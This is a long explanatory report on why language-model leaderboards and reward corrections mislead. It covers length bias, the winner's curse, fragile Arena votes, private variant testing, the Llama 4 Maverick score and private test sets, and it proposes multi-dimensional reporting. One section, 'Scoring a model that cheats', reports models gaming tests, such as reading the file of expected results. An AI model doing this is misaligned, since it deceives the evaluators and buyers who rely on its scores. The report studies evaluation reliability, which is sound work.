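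### What the published remedies have shown

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in rewards, including those on length described here. None reported enough to show that a remedy removed one bias without shifting training toward another. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these, calibration and the removal of a length direction, came from Lamparth and colleagues' own selection experiment. Another 12 reported better answers after training or selection but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a shift to another bias. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the remedy's effect on the quality of the resulting answers.

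The standard is demanding, so the 30 remedies did not necessarily fail, and some of the 12 with better answers may have succeeded completely. A few researchers tracked length or refusals in the resulting answers, but none measured confidence, the feature that changed in the Llama experiment.

### Checking a corrected reward

A developer can carry out the missing checks by comparing the answers that result from the original and corrected rewards:

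1. Start from the same language model and train it once on each reward, with all other settings equal. A cheaper first step is to sample 64 answers per question and keep the one that each reward scores highest. Selection can only choose among answers the model already writes, so a promising correction still needs a short training run.
2. Measure the length of the resulting answers, and the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question. Record the spread of rewards before and after the correction.
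3. Ask the model to state its confidence in each answer, and compare that confidence with how often it is right.
4. Test sycophancy by challenging correct answers and counting how many the model abandons.
5. Measure correctness on free-form questions as well as multiple-choice ones, since MMLU alone would have missed the 15-point loss on TriviaQA. The grader should use an answer key or a standard independent of the reward.
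6. If correctness falls, try a fraction of the correction. If a smaller correction does better than none, the original one was too strong. If no fraction helps, the correction is probably removing something useful.

Several runs are necessary because training can turn out differently with each seed. In the Llama experiment, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty ran from 29% to 52%, even with four seeds and 1,000 questions. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the comparison with a starting model from a different family, since the same correction can help one model and harm another. Even then, a good result covers only the features that the developer measured. The model could still have learned to use heavier formatting or refuse more often.

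None of these papers tests the remedies at the scale of leading models. The substitution experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 600 steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The selection experiment used answers from a 1-billion-parameter model, and Bu and colleagues' comparison of trained models used a 7-billion-parameter model. A much larger model might keep its accuracy under a penalty that harms a small one, or longer training might reveal biases that did not appear within 600 steps.

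## Checking whether the leader's position is real

A model can lead a ranking without being the best model in it, even if the ranking corrects for answer length. It may have been lucky with the questions or the voters. Its developer may have entered many versions and published only the best score, entered a version that customers can't use, or trained the model on the test. Luck is the easiest to check for, because anyone with the question-by-question results can do it. The other checks depend on what developers and leaderboard operators disclose.

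### The winner's curse

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model that could solve 77% of all tasks of this kind would probably score slightly above or below 77% on these 500, with a standard error of nearly two points. Suppose ten models all have this ability and their errors are independent. The highest of their scores will then average about 80%, although each model's true rate is 77%. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high by chance, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Real inflation is smaller than in this example because the models all attempt the same tasks, and an easy set of tasks raises every score without favoring any one model.

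Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the inflation by rerunning the contest many times on part of the test. For SWE-bench Verified, they:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all 173 entries on those tasks, and note how far the winner's score exceeds its own score on the full 500.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the excess, and multiply it by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a score on 500 tasks is less noisy than one on 268.

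The draw contains fewer than 500 tasks because a full-sized draw would mean treating the small gaps between published scores as real differences in ability, when they may be due to luck.

In a snapshot from February 2026, two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Both ran Claude 4.5 Opus, but in different agent software. The method estimates that their scores are inflated by 0.9 points. Correcting for inflation lowers them to 78.3% and the third entry from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the lead shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1. The correction matters most for claims of a new record. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

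To test the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. They chose a winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after. The correction removes most of the inflation, but the corrected score is still not reliable to within a few tenths of a point.

### Rank intervals

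The same random draws show how secure each place is. The two leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry in 26.4%. For both leaders, the 80% rank interval, which covers at least 80% of the draws and leaves out the extremes at either end, runs from first to sixth.

Xu and colleagues then group the entries into tiers. They start a tier with the top entry and add the next one down as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 entries are in the leading tier.

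The rank that all 13 have in common is sixth, so being in the tier doesn't mean that an entry could be the best. Two of them are tied for ninth place, with intervals from 5th to 21st, and very probably aren't the best. The size of the tier also depends on the chosen interval, since 95% intervals put 24 entries in it and 99% intervals put 29. A buyer can judge which models might be first by how often each one came first in the draws.

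Tests with few questions separate models poorly. On Tau2 Airline, a customer-service test with 50 tasks, five of the seven models are in the leading tier, and the winner's score is about three points too high. Halving that inflation would take roughly four times as many tasks. The method also doesn't account for the different answers a model could give on a second run, and it can't detect whether a model trained on the tasks.

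### Removing two votes

Ratings based on votes are noisy too. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing as few as two votes from a public set of 57,477 would change which model ranks first on Arena.

The data are old. The two leading models were GPT-4 previews from November 2023 and January 2024, and the current text leaderboard has about 160 times as many votes. The paper is inconsistent about the original order of the two previews, but the result makes sense only if the November version started in second place. It had lost one vote to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and another to StripedHyena, ranked 45th, and removing those two votes moved it into first.

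The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ratings to confirm that the order has changed. It uses estimates because trying every possible pair of votes would take far too long. Surprising results have the most influence. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning and it loses, that vote lowers its rating nine times as much as an expected win raises it.

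But even surprising votes have little effect. For a model with 5,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, deleting two surprising losses raises its rating by about a quarter of a point. The two GPT-4 previews must have been within a fraction of a point of each other, so voters were almost equally likely to choose either. The study shows that nobody should have called either one the winner, but not that two careless votes can overturn a clear lead. Removing two votes at random would hardly ever change the ranking. If a model had 20,000 votes and trailed by seven points, the gap between first and second place in November 2026, it would take 200 to 400 carefully chosen removals for it to catch up.

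Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other rankings.

| Data | Removed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

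MT-Bench's ranking may be sturdier because it compares only six models, whose strengths may lie further apart. This is a simpler explanation than the suggested one, that experts judged carefully written questions. A small gap at the top makes any ranking fragile, however good the data. The basketball result supports this, because 17 games out of more than 100,000 were enough to change the top team, even though nobody votes on who won a game.

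In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the study's senior author, Tamara Broderick, warns against assuming that a leader whose place depends on two or three votes will consistently outperform its rivals in use. The warning also applies to secure leads, since a model that leads by seven points wins barely more than half the time.

### Publishing the best of ten

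A developer benefits more from luck if it can test several variants of a model and publish only the best result. Suppose it privately enters ten equally good variants, and each variant's rating has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly what a model has after 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. The highest of the ten ratings is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rating, so the developer gains about 15 points by publishing only that one.

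| Variants tested | Expected advantage in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 19 |
| 50 | 22 |

Fifteen points is about twice the gap between first and second place on the November 2026 table. The developer gets most of the benefit from the first few variants, so a limit of ten would prevent little of it.

In practice, variants differ in quality, which makes the published lead larger but the share due to luck smaller. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10, the highest-scoring of ten leads the average variant by about 34 points. About 28 of those points are real, and seven are luck. The 28 points are real only in the sense that voters prefer the variant, which could be because it is more accurate or because it writes longer and friendlier answers than the other nine.

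### Private testing on Arena

In early 2025, several large developers were testing this way. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google were on the main site between January and March 2025. Meta was testing its variants in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models. Arena published scores only for models that became publicly available, so a developer could drop the variants that did badly.

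Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. They disclosed this stake in the result. They counted private variants using battles they collected from the site themselves, so outsiders can't easily check the counts.

They also tried private testing themselves, entering the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so this 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. This 38-point gap is large enough that it probably reflects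 a real difference between the versions.

Private testing also gives developers data. Developers who serve their own models see every prompt Arena sends them, but those who rely on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Part of the difference arose because the site showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, a Google model and an OpenAI model each took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from Reka, a smaller company.

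To test whether Arena data help, researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of them. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings, some more successfully than others.

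Singh and colleagues reported that testing ten variants could add about 100 points to a score. LMArena replied that this came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between variants. The objection is sound, because elsewhere in the same paper the simulated gain is only about 50 points for 20 variants. By the formula behind the table above, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second requires 27, and Singh and colleagues measured neither spread from real variants. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which is reasonable for luck alone and still larger than the gap between the top two models.

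**Fresh votes.** LMArena also argued that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after release. It does, but how quickly depends on the number of new votes. If each of ten variants gets 2,000 votes, luck adds about 12 points to the top variant's score. About six of those points remain after another 2,000 votes, counted together with the old ones, and about one remains after another 20,000.

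LMArena believes that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This approach is fair to a developer who wants to please Arena's voters, but less fair to a rival who entered one model and published whatever score it got.

LMArena pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were consistent with each other. Singh and colleagues would presumably agree, because a developer benefits from private testing precisely when identical models get different scores by chance.

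LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy published in March 2024. It also said that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from university laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts can be true, because a policy open to everyone can still mostly benefit companies with many variants to test.

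LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the data and that the paper had undercounted them at 8.8%. But the paper's 8.9% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models, whose developers release only the weights, gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience.

The experiment on training with Arena data measured the gain on ArenaHard, which uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge instead of people's votes, as LMArena correctly pointed out. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and Arena, but a correlation across existing models doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a new one on Arena's prompts. The experiment makes it likely that the data help on Arena, though it doesn't show how much.

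LMArena announced three changes in the same reply. It would state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, mark retired models, and label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. The label would apply only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, so a developer with exactly ten would avoid it. The earlier example also suggests that 2,000 new votes remove only about half of the advantage. The site didn't accept the paper's main recommendation, to publish the score of every variant. Publishing those scores would let readers work out the advantage themselves.

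### Llama 4 Maverick

A score is useful to a buyer only if it belongs to the model on sale. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

The version on Arena wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, while the released version was much plainer. After users noticed the difference, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and said that style and tone had been an important factor in its score. Arena also said that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta hadn't interpreted the rules the way Arena expected developers to. It said it would update its policies. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that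 the company experiments with many custom variants, and described this one as a chat-optimised version that also did well on Arena.

Arena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd. Style control would not have revealed the problem. It had lowered the experimental version only to fifth, perhaps because it doesn't adjust for emoji or an eager tone.

The people who voted for the experimental version did prefer its answers. The mistake was to treat its score as the score of a model that wrote differently. A buyer can avoid this by checking that the exact version name on the leaderboard matches the one on the price list. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed the two would match.

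A version name is not always enough, because many models let users set how much effort to spend on reasoning. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an October 2026 report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives Claude Opus 5.5's scores on one widely used index as 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, with the cost per task falling from $10.04 to $0.98. A company that relies on the top score but runs the model at the lowest setting gets a model that would rank far lower.

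### Keeping the questions private

That index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. Because models can be trained on public test questions, the company has moved toward private ones. When it introduced version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index in September 2026, it said it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 followed in October.

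Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine tests, grouped into knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, with a quarter of the weight on each group. Three of the tests use private tasks and carry 35% of the weight between them:

- AA-Briefcase (15%) sets tasks from business projects that run over several weeks, with thousands of source files.
- FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) asks for changes to real open-source software, and checks whether the project's maintainer would accept them.
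- AutomationBench-AA (5%) has models carry out office work across several simulated applications.

Other tests hide only the answers. IT之家 puts the protected share, counting both kinds, at 60%. It was 40% in version 4.2, according to a copy of the company's announcement in the newsletter The Code.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 28 October that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on version 5. IT之家 still listed Claude Opus 5.5 first in its account of the launch, probably because it used figures from before Artificial Analysis added Carbon. It also reported that the best open-weight model had trailed the leader by three points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out. The best model that people could already download was 26 points behind.

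IT之家 concludes that private questions removed the gains developers had made from public ones. The results for individual tests don't support this well. The two tests where IT之家 finds the most obvious gaps, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both have public questions. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi scored 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. On FrontierCode, which is private, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and beat two proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Luna. Version 5 also added harder tasks and changed the weights, so the open models may have lost ground because they are worse at the new tasks. To isolate the effect of training on public questions, the company would have to write new private questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones and see which models do worse on them.

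Keeping the questions private protects a ranking only partly. Artificial Analysis runs many models through their developers' own services, so the developers' computers receive the questions, though not the answers. Secrecy also doesn't prevent bias in the judging. AA-Briefcase combines a checklist with comparisons in which model judges choose the submission with the deeper analysis and the one that looks more professional. The company draws its judges from three developers to reduce favouritism toward any one family of models, but all three could still favour long reports. A model trained to match these preferences would score higher even on questions it had never seen.

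### Scoring a model that cheats

A model can also game a test while taking it, for example by finding the file that holds the expected results. Whoever runs the test must then decide how to score the attempt. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks one of its rules, even if it completes everything else.

The decision about how to treat cheating can matter more than any difference between leading models. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three used the same model and the same attempts, and differed only in how they treated cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

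Counting a cheated attempt as a failure gives the lowest estimate, which may be too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as a success gives the highest estimate, but credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out makes the remaining tasks easier than the original set if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, so a ranking by time horizon could put the same model in very different places depending on the rule used. The ranking's operator should state next to the score how cheated attempts were counted and what share of attempts they made up.

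## Reporting several dimensions instead of one

A ranking's owner can publish several measurements for each model and let readers decide how much each one matters. But a table with twenty columns doesn't help much when someone has to choose a model, and most readers would probably sort it by one column and stop there. The owner can make it more useful in six steps:

1. Name the decision and the people it affects.
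2. Choose the dimensions, and drop any that add nothing new.
3. Set a minimum level for any dimension where one failure spoils the rest.
4. Show how uncertain each number is.
5. Find the Pareto frontier, which is the set of models that no other model matches or beats on every dimension while beating them on at least one.
6. Let readers set their own weights and see how the order changes.

### The decision and its users

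Suppose a health insurer wants a model to answer customers' questions about what their policies cover. It tests four models on 500 questions. Staff mark the answers against the policy documents. Customers compare each answer with one from the insurer's current system, without knowing which is which.

| Model | Preference win rate | Correct answers | Answers with unsupported claims | Median tokens |
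|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 62% | 71% | 9% | 620 |
| Q | 55% | 74% | 5% | 310 |
| R | 49% | 70% | 6% | 280 |
| S | 47% | 69% | 10% | 640 |

P leads if only preference counts. But a customer who relies on a claim the policy documents don't support may pay for treatment the insurer won't cover. A company that wants help inventing product names could leave out the column for unsupported claims.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, starts with the purpose of an evaluation because it affects which tests to use and how to score and report them. It also recommends measuring the components of an ability separately. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help a buyer choose when different models do best on different components.

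### Choosing the dimensions

For a chatbot, a sensible starting list is correctness, unsupported claims, preference with and without length control, answer length, and cost. Some of these may be redundant. If all four models charged the same price per token and wrote nothing but the answer, cost would duplicate answer length. Cost becomes a separate dimension when prices differ, or when a model generates thousands of reasoning tokens that the customer never sees.

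Controlling for length can change which model ranks first on preference. Suppose the insurer's current system writes 400 tokens per answer, and each extra hundred tokens adds 0.15 to the log-odds of winning. At equal length, P's win rate falls from 62% to 54% and Q's rises from 55% to 58%, while R's would be 53% and S's 38%. Q already beats P on the other three measures, so P is on the frontier only if the insurer uses the uncorrected win rate. There is a case for using it, because customers would receive P's answers at their actual length. The insurer should publish both figures but use only one to find the frontier, since otherwise a model could stay on it by doing well on either.

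Extra dimensions quickly make the frontier too long to be useful. If 20 models are scored on unrelated dimensions, the frontier contains on average about 4 models for two dimensions, 7 for three, 11 for four and 16 for six. Real measurements are related, partly because of the general factor, so real frontiers are usually shorter. But a dimension that repeats another with a little added noise can still keep a poor model on the frontier.

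Two highly correlated columns can both be worth keeping. In the example, length and unsupported claims rank the models in almost the same order, because a longer answer has more chances to include a mistake. If P made mistakes at the same rate per token but wrote only 310 tokens, about 4.6% of its answers would contain an unsupported claim, slightly fewer than Q's 5%. The insurer should still use the rate per answer, since customers read the whole answer. It should also keep both columns, because a future model might write long answers without making more mistakes.

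Users also need to agree which direction is better on each dimension. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, shows how this can fail. Scale AI built it with CAISSI, the AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to study knowledge that could serve good or harmful ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best models were about 67% accurate, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Higher accuracy on such questions helps poisoners as well as chemists, so a publisher can't simply treat it as an improvement.

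Stanford's HELM project is the best-known attempt to report many dimensions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) measured accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Stanford has since split HELM into separate leaderboards. HELM Capabilities ranks models by their average score on five tests, while HELM Safety covers harmful behaviour. Each table is easier to read than the original, but a reader who cares about both capability and safety has to combine them.

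### Measuring unnecessary length

Median length doesn't show how much of an answer the reader needed. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure the excess with a benchmark called YapBench. It has 304 prompts for which a short answer is best:

- 60 are empty or vague messages, such as "help" or "1", which call for a brief acknowledgment or a request to clarify.
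- 126 are factual questions with a very short answer, such as who wrote *1984*.
- 118 ask for a single line of code or a single command.

The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt. A model's score on a prompt is

excess length = max(0, length of its answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer),

measured in characters. They take the median for each kind of prompt and average the three medians to get the YapIndex. If the question is the freezing point of water in Celsius and the sufficient answer is "0", a 147-character reply that adds Fahrenheit and a note about pressure has an excess of 146.

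Across 76 models, the YapIndex ranged from 22.7 to 1,427.

| Model | Vague messages | Facts | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 have nearly the same verbosity index but are verbose in different situations. GPT-5 gives facts with almost no added comment and writes at length when a request is unclear, while Grok does the reverse. Borisov and colleagues therefore consider a single verbosity score insufficient and also publish the category scores.

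GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, came first. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation between release date and YapIndex was only 0.21 over the 57 models with known dates, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Settings can matter much more. With reasoning switched on, Qwen-Plus's index rose from 267 to 800, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 426 to 215. The count excludes reasoning traces wherever the provider reported them separately.

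The YapBench results fit some of the evidence from human votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth when Scale AI adjusted its ranking of models for length, and it ranks 68th for brevity on YapBench. By YapBench's standard, at least some of the length of its answers to simple requests is unnecessary.

YapBench doesn't check whether an answer is correct, because its developers assumed that almost any current model could answer these questions. A program that replied "?" to every prompt would therefore rank first. The benchmark also doesn't show whether 620 tokens are too many for a question about insurance. The insurer could apply the same method to its own questions by having staff write the shortest sufficient answers. If these had a median of 250 tokens, P's typical answer would be about 370 tokens too long and Q's about 60.

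### Minimum levels and uncertainty

A minimum level (or a maximum, for something harmful) prevents a good result on one dimension from making up for an unacceptable one on another. If the insurer allows unsupported claims in at most 6% of answers, P and S are excluded, despite P's lead in preference. The weakest-link score has a similar purpose, but it compares raw numbers from different tests, while the insurer's limit applies to one dimension in its own units.

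The limit can decide the outcome. A limit of 5% would also remove R, and a limit of 9% would let P back in. The insurer should therefore choose the limit before it sees the results, based on how much an unsupported claim harms a customer.

With 500 questions, the 95% intervals for the share of answers with unsupported claims are about 7% to 12% for P and 8% to 13% for S, so both clearly fail. The intervals for Q and R are about 3% to 7% and 4% to 8%, so neither has clearly passed. The insurer would need more than 2,000 questions to be confident that a model with Q's observed rate was below the limit. It could run a larger test, or have staff check some of the answers while it collects more data.

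An interval also depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a test's particular questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider range of similar questions. If Q always gets the same 370 of the insurer's 500 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 74%. Its accuracy on new questions from customers is still uncertain by nearly four points either way, because the insurer might have chosen easy questions for the test.

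NIST compared the two measures using results from 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A publisher can report either measure but has to say which. The insurer needs generalized accuracy, since its customers won't limit themselves to the test questions.

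The insurer should test differences between models directly, using the same questions for each. Rank intervals are useful for a long table, but with four models it is simpler to give the difference on each dimension and its margin of error.

### Finding the Pareto frontier

P and Q both beat S on all four measures, so nobody who cares only about these measures should choose S. P's leads of two points in correctness and one point in unsupported claims could each be due to chance. But Q leads S by five points on each of those two measures, so S can be ruled out without comparing it to P.

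R remains on the frontier only because its answers are 30 tokens shorter than Q's. Q is more popular, more accurate and less likely to make an unsupported claim. Thirty tokens is about 20 words, a difference few customers would notice. If the insurer treats differences of less than 50 tokens as ties, Q beats R too. The insurer should state that margin, since a small margin can decide whether a model stays on the list.

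The frontier and the limit can be applied in either order, because a model that beats or matches another on every dimension also passes any limit the other passes. The 6% limit leaves Q and R, and adding the 50-token margin leaves only Q.

A useless model can stay on the frontier by being extreme on one dimension. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no unsupported claims and write only a few tokens, so no real model could remove it from the frontier. The insurer therefore also needs a minimum for correctness, such as 65%.

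### Letting readers set the weights

A buyer still has to choose one model. The procedure sometimes leaves only one, as with Q, but a buyer who set no limit on unsupported claims would be left with P, Q and R. That buyer would have to decide how much of one quality to give up for another.

Percentages such as "30% for accuracy" are hard to interpret, because their effect depends on how the publisher scales each measurement. It is easier to state an exchange rate, such as how many points of preference a reader would give up for one more correct answer in a hundred. In its simplest form, the score is

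preference + correct answers − answers with unsupported claims,

with each measured in percentage points. Readers can then change what each point is worth.

| Weights | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equal, length ignored | 124 | 124 | 113 | 106 |
| Preference counts double | 186 | 179 | 162 | 153 |
| Unsupported claims count five times | 88 | 104 | 89 | 66 |
| All equal, minus 2 points per 100 tokens | 111.6 | 117.8 | 107.4 | 93.2 |

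P and Q tie when all three count equally, so a small change in the weights can put either one ahead. R passes P when unsupported claims count five times as much. With the first three weights equal, R passes Q only if a reader values a saving of 100 tokens at more than about 37 points. S can't come first under any positive weights.

Critics can fairly say that this brings back the weights the publisher was trying to avoid, and that the publisher has also influenced the result by choosing the dimensions and limits. But a reader who disagrees can change the weights and see whether the choice of model changes. The publisher should show the range of weights for which each model leads, because most readers will otherwise use whichever setting appears first.

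Weighted sums can also keep a reasonable compromise from ever ranking first. Suppose a fifth model, T, has a 58% win rate, 72% correct answers, unsupported claims in 7.5% of answers, and a median length of 480 tokens. No other model beats it on every dimension. But T is slightly worse than the average of P and Q on each one, so at least one of them will outscore it whatever the weights. A buyer who needs a win rate of at least 57% and unsupported claims in no more than 8% of answers would still have to choose T, because no other model meets both limits. A publisher should therefore let readers set limits as well as weights.

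### The software and settings behind a score

The table also has to identify what the publisher tested. Many models now work through a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its memory. A model might solve 63% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness, which works the same way for every provider, and 95% with one built by its developer.

The lower score can be compared with those of other models tested on the standard harness. The higher score shows what the model can do with software that suits it, which matters to customers who will use that software. But listing the 95% beside another model's result on the standard harness would not be a like-for-like comparison, because the two were measured with different software.

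As NAAIMES argues, evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but whether they should give every model the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To find the best that each model can do, an evaluator may have to adapt the prompt to the model.

A score is also more useful when reported with the cost of achieving it. The ARC Prize Foundation reports the cost per task on its ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests. On the first test, ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task. A hypothetical rival that scored 99% at $10 per task would rank higher on accuracy, but few people would pay that much more for one percentage point. Reporting both numbers lets buyers, rather than the publisher, decide how much a point of accuracy is worth.

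*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examines the same problem in public results for agents. On the telecom part of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, o4-mini's success rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four ways of running the test. Cost could also change which model was preferable. In a comparison of four systems, the preferred model changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o4-mini once a user valued saving a dollar per attempt as much as about five percentage points of success.

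The choice of grader can also affect which model comes first. AgentRewardBench has expert verdicts on 1,302 attempts at web tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by those verdicts, but GPT-4o ranks first when GPT-4o-mini does the grading. GPT-4o-mini also overestimated the success rate by 7.9 points. The top two models were only about one point apart in the experts' raw results, so even a small grading error could reverse their order.

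Huang's method starts by stating what a score is meant to estimate and checking that the data cover it. It then counts one system as better only if the interval for the difference excludes zero and the difference is at least two percentage points. He applied this to the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, giving each of its 12 software projects equal weight. Only five of the 45 possible pairs had a stable winner. The result for one more pair depended on how the projects were weighted, and the other 39 could not be decided from the data. When he widened the intervals to allow for making 45 comparisons at once, none excluded zero.

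That result is partly due to equal weighting, which counts projects with few tasks as much as projects with many and so gives chance a larger effect. One leader's interval ran from 69.0% to 83.3%, about twice as wide as it would be for its ordinary success rate on 500 tasks. A buyer who cares about the original mix of tasks could therefore tell more of the pairs apart, though probably still not most of the close ones. Huang recommends reporting cost, speed, repeated attempts and the software around the model as separate dimensions when they matter.

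### Predicting performance in use

Even a precise result may not predict how well a model will work for the buyer. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a contest for industrial agents with 149 teams. For planning tasks, the rank correlation between the public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation was 0.69 over 20 teams. For carrying out tasks, it was −0.13 over only 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is more reliable, but the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, and scores were 11.3 points lower on average in the hidden evaluation.

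Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to give weight to "predictive validity", how well a ranking on one set of tasks predicts the ranking on another. They propose three tests: hold back some tasks at random, hold back a whole category, or change the wording of the tasks without changing their meaning. One study they draw on shows why the second and third tests matter. An agent's success rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the vaguer language of equipment operators.

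Their proposed ranking formula is less convincing:

score = α × (average result) − β × (variation in rank across the three tests) − γ × (spread of results across tasks).

This formula produces another single number, using three weights. Patel and colleagues would choose the weights that best predict results on new tasks, which is better than choosing them arbitrarily, but they haven't yet fitted or tested the formula. They also have no data linking any ranking to results in industrial use. Their case for reporting several dimensions is stronger. In another of the studies, a simple method of looking up information reached 50% to 68% accuracy in under 20 seconds, while a more elaborate one reached about 90% but took around two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. That study had only ten tasks, but a difference that large shows why an accuracy ranking isn't enough for someone who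 needs a quick answer.

An average can also hide differences in reliability. Suppose two agents both average 70%, but one always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and the other has a 70% chance on every task. Over four attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds every time on 70% of tasks, while the second does so on only about 24%. A buyer can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't predict when the second will fail. Yet a leaderboard that counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds would put the second agent far ahead, with about 99% against 70%.

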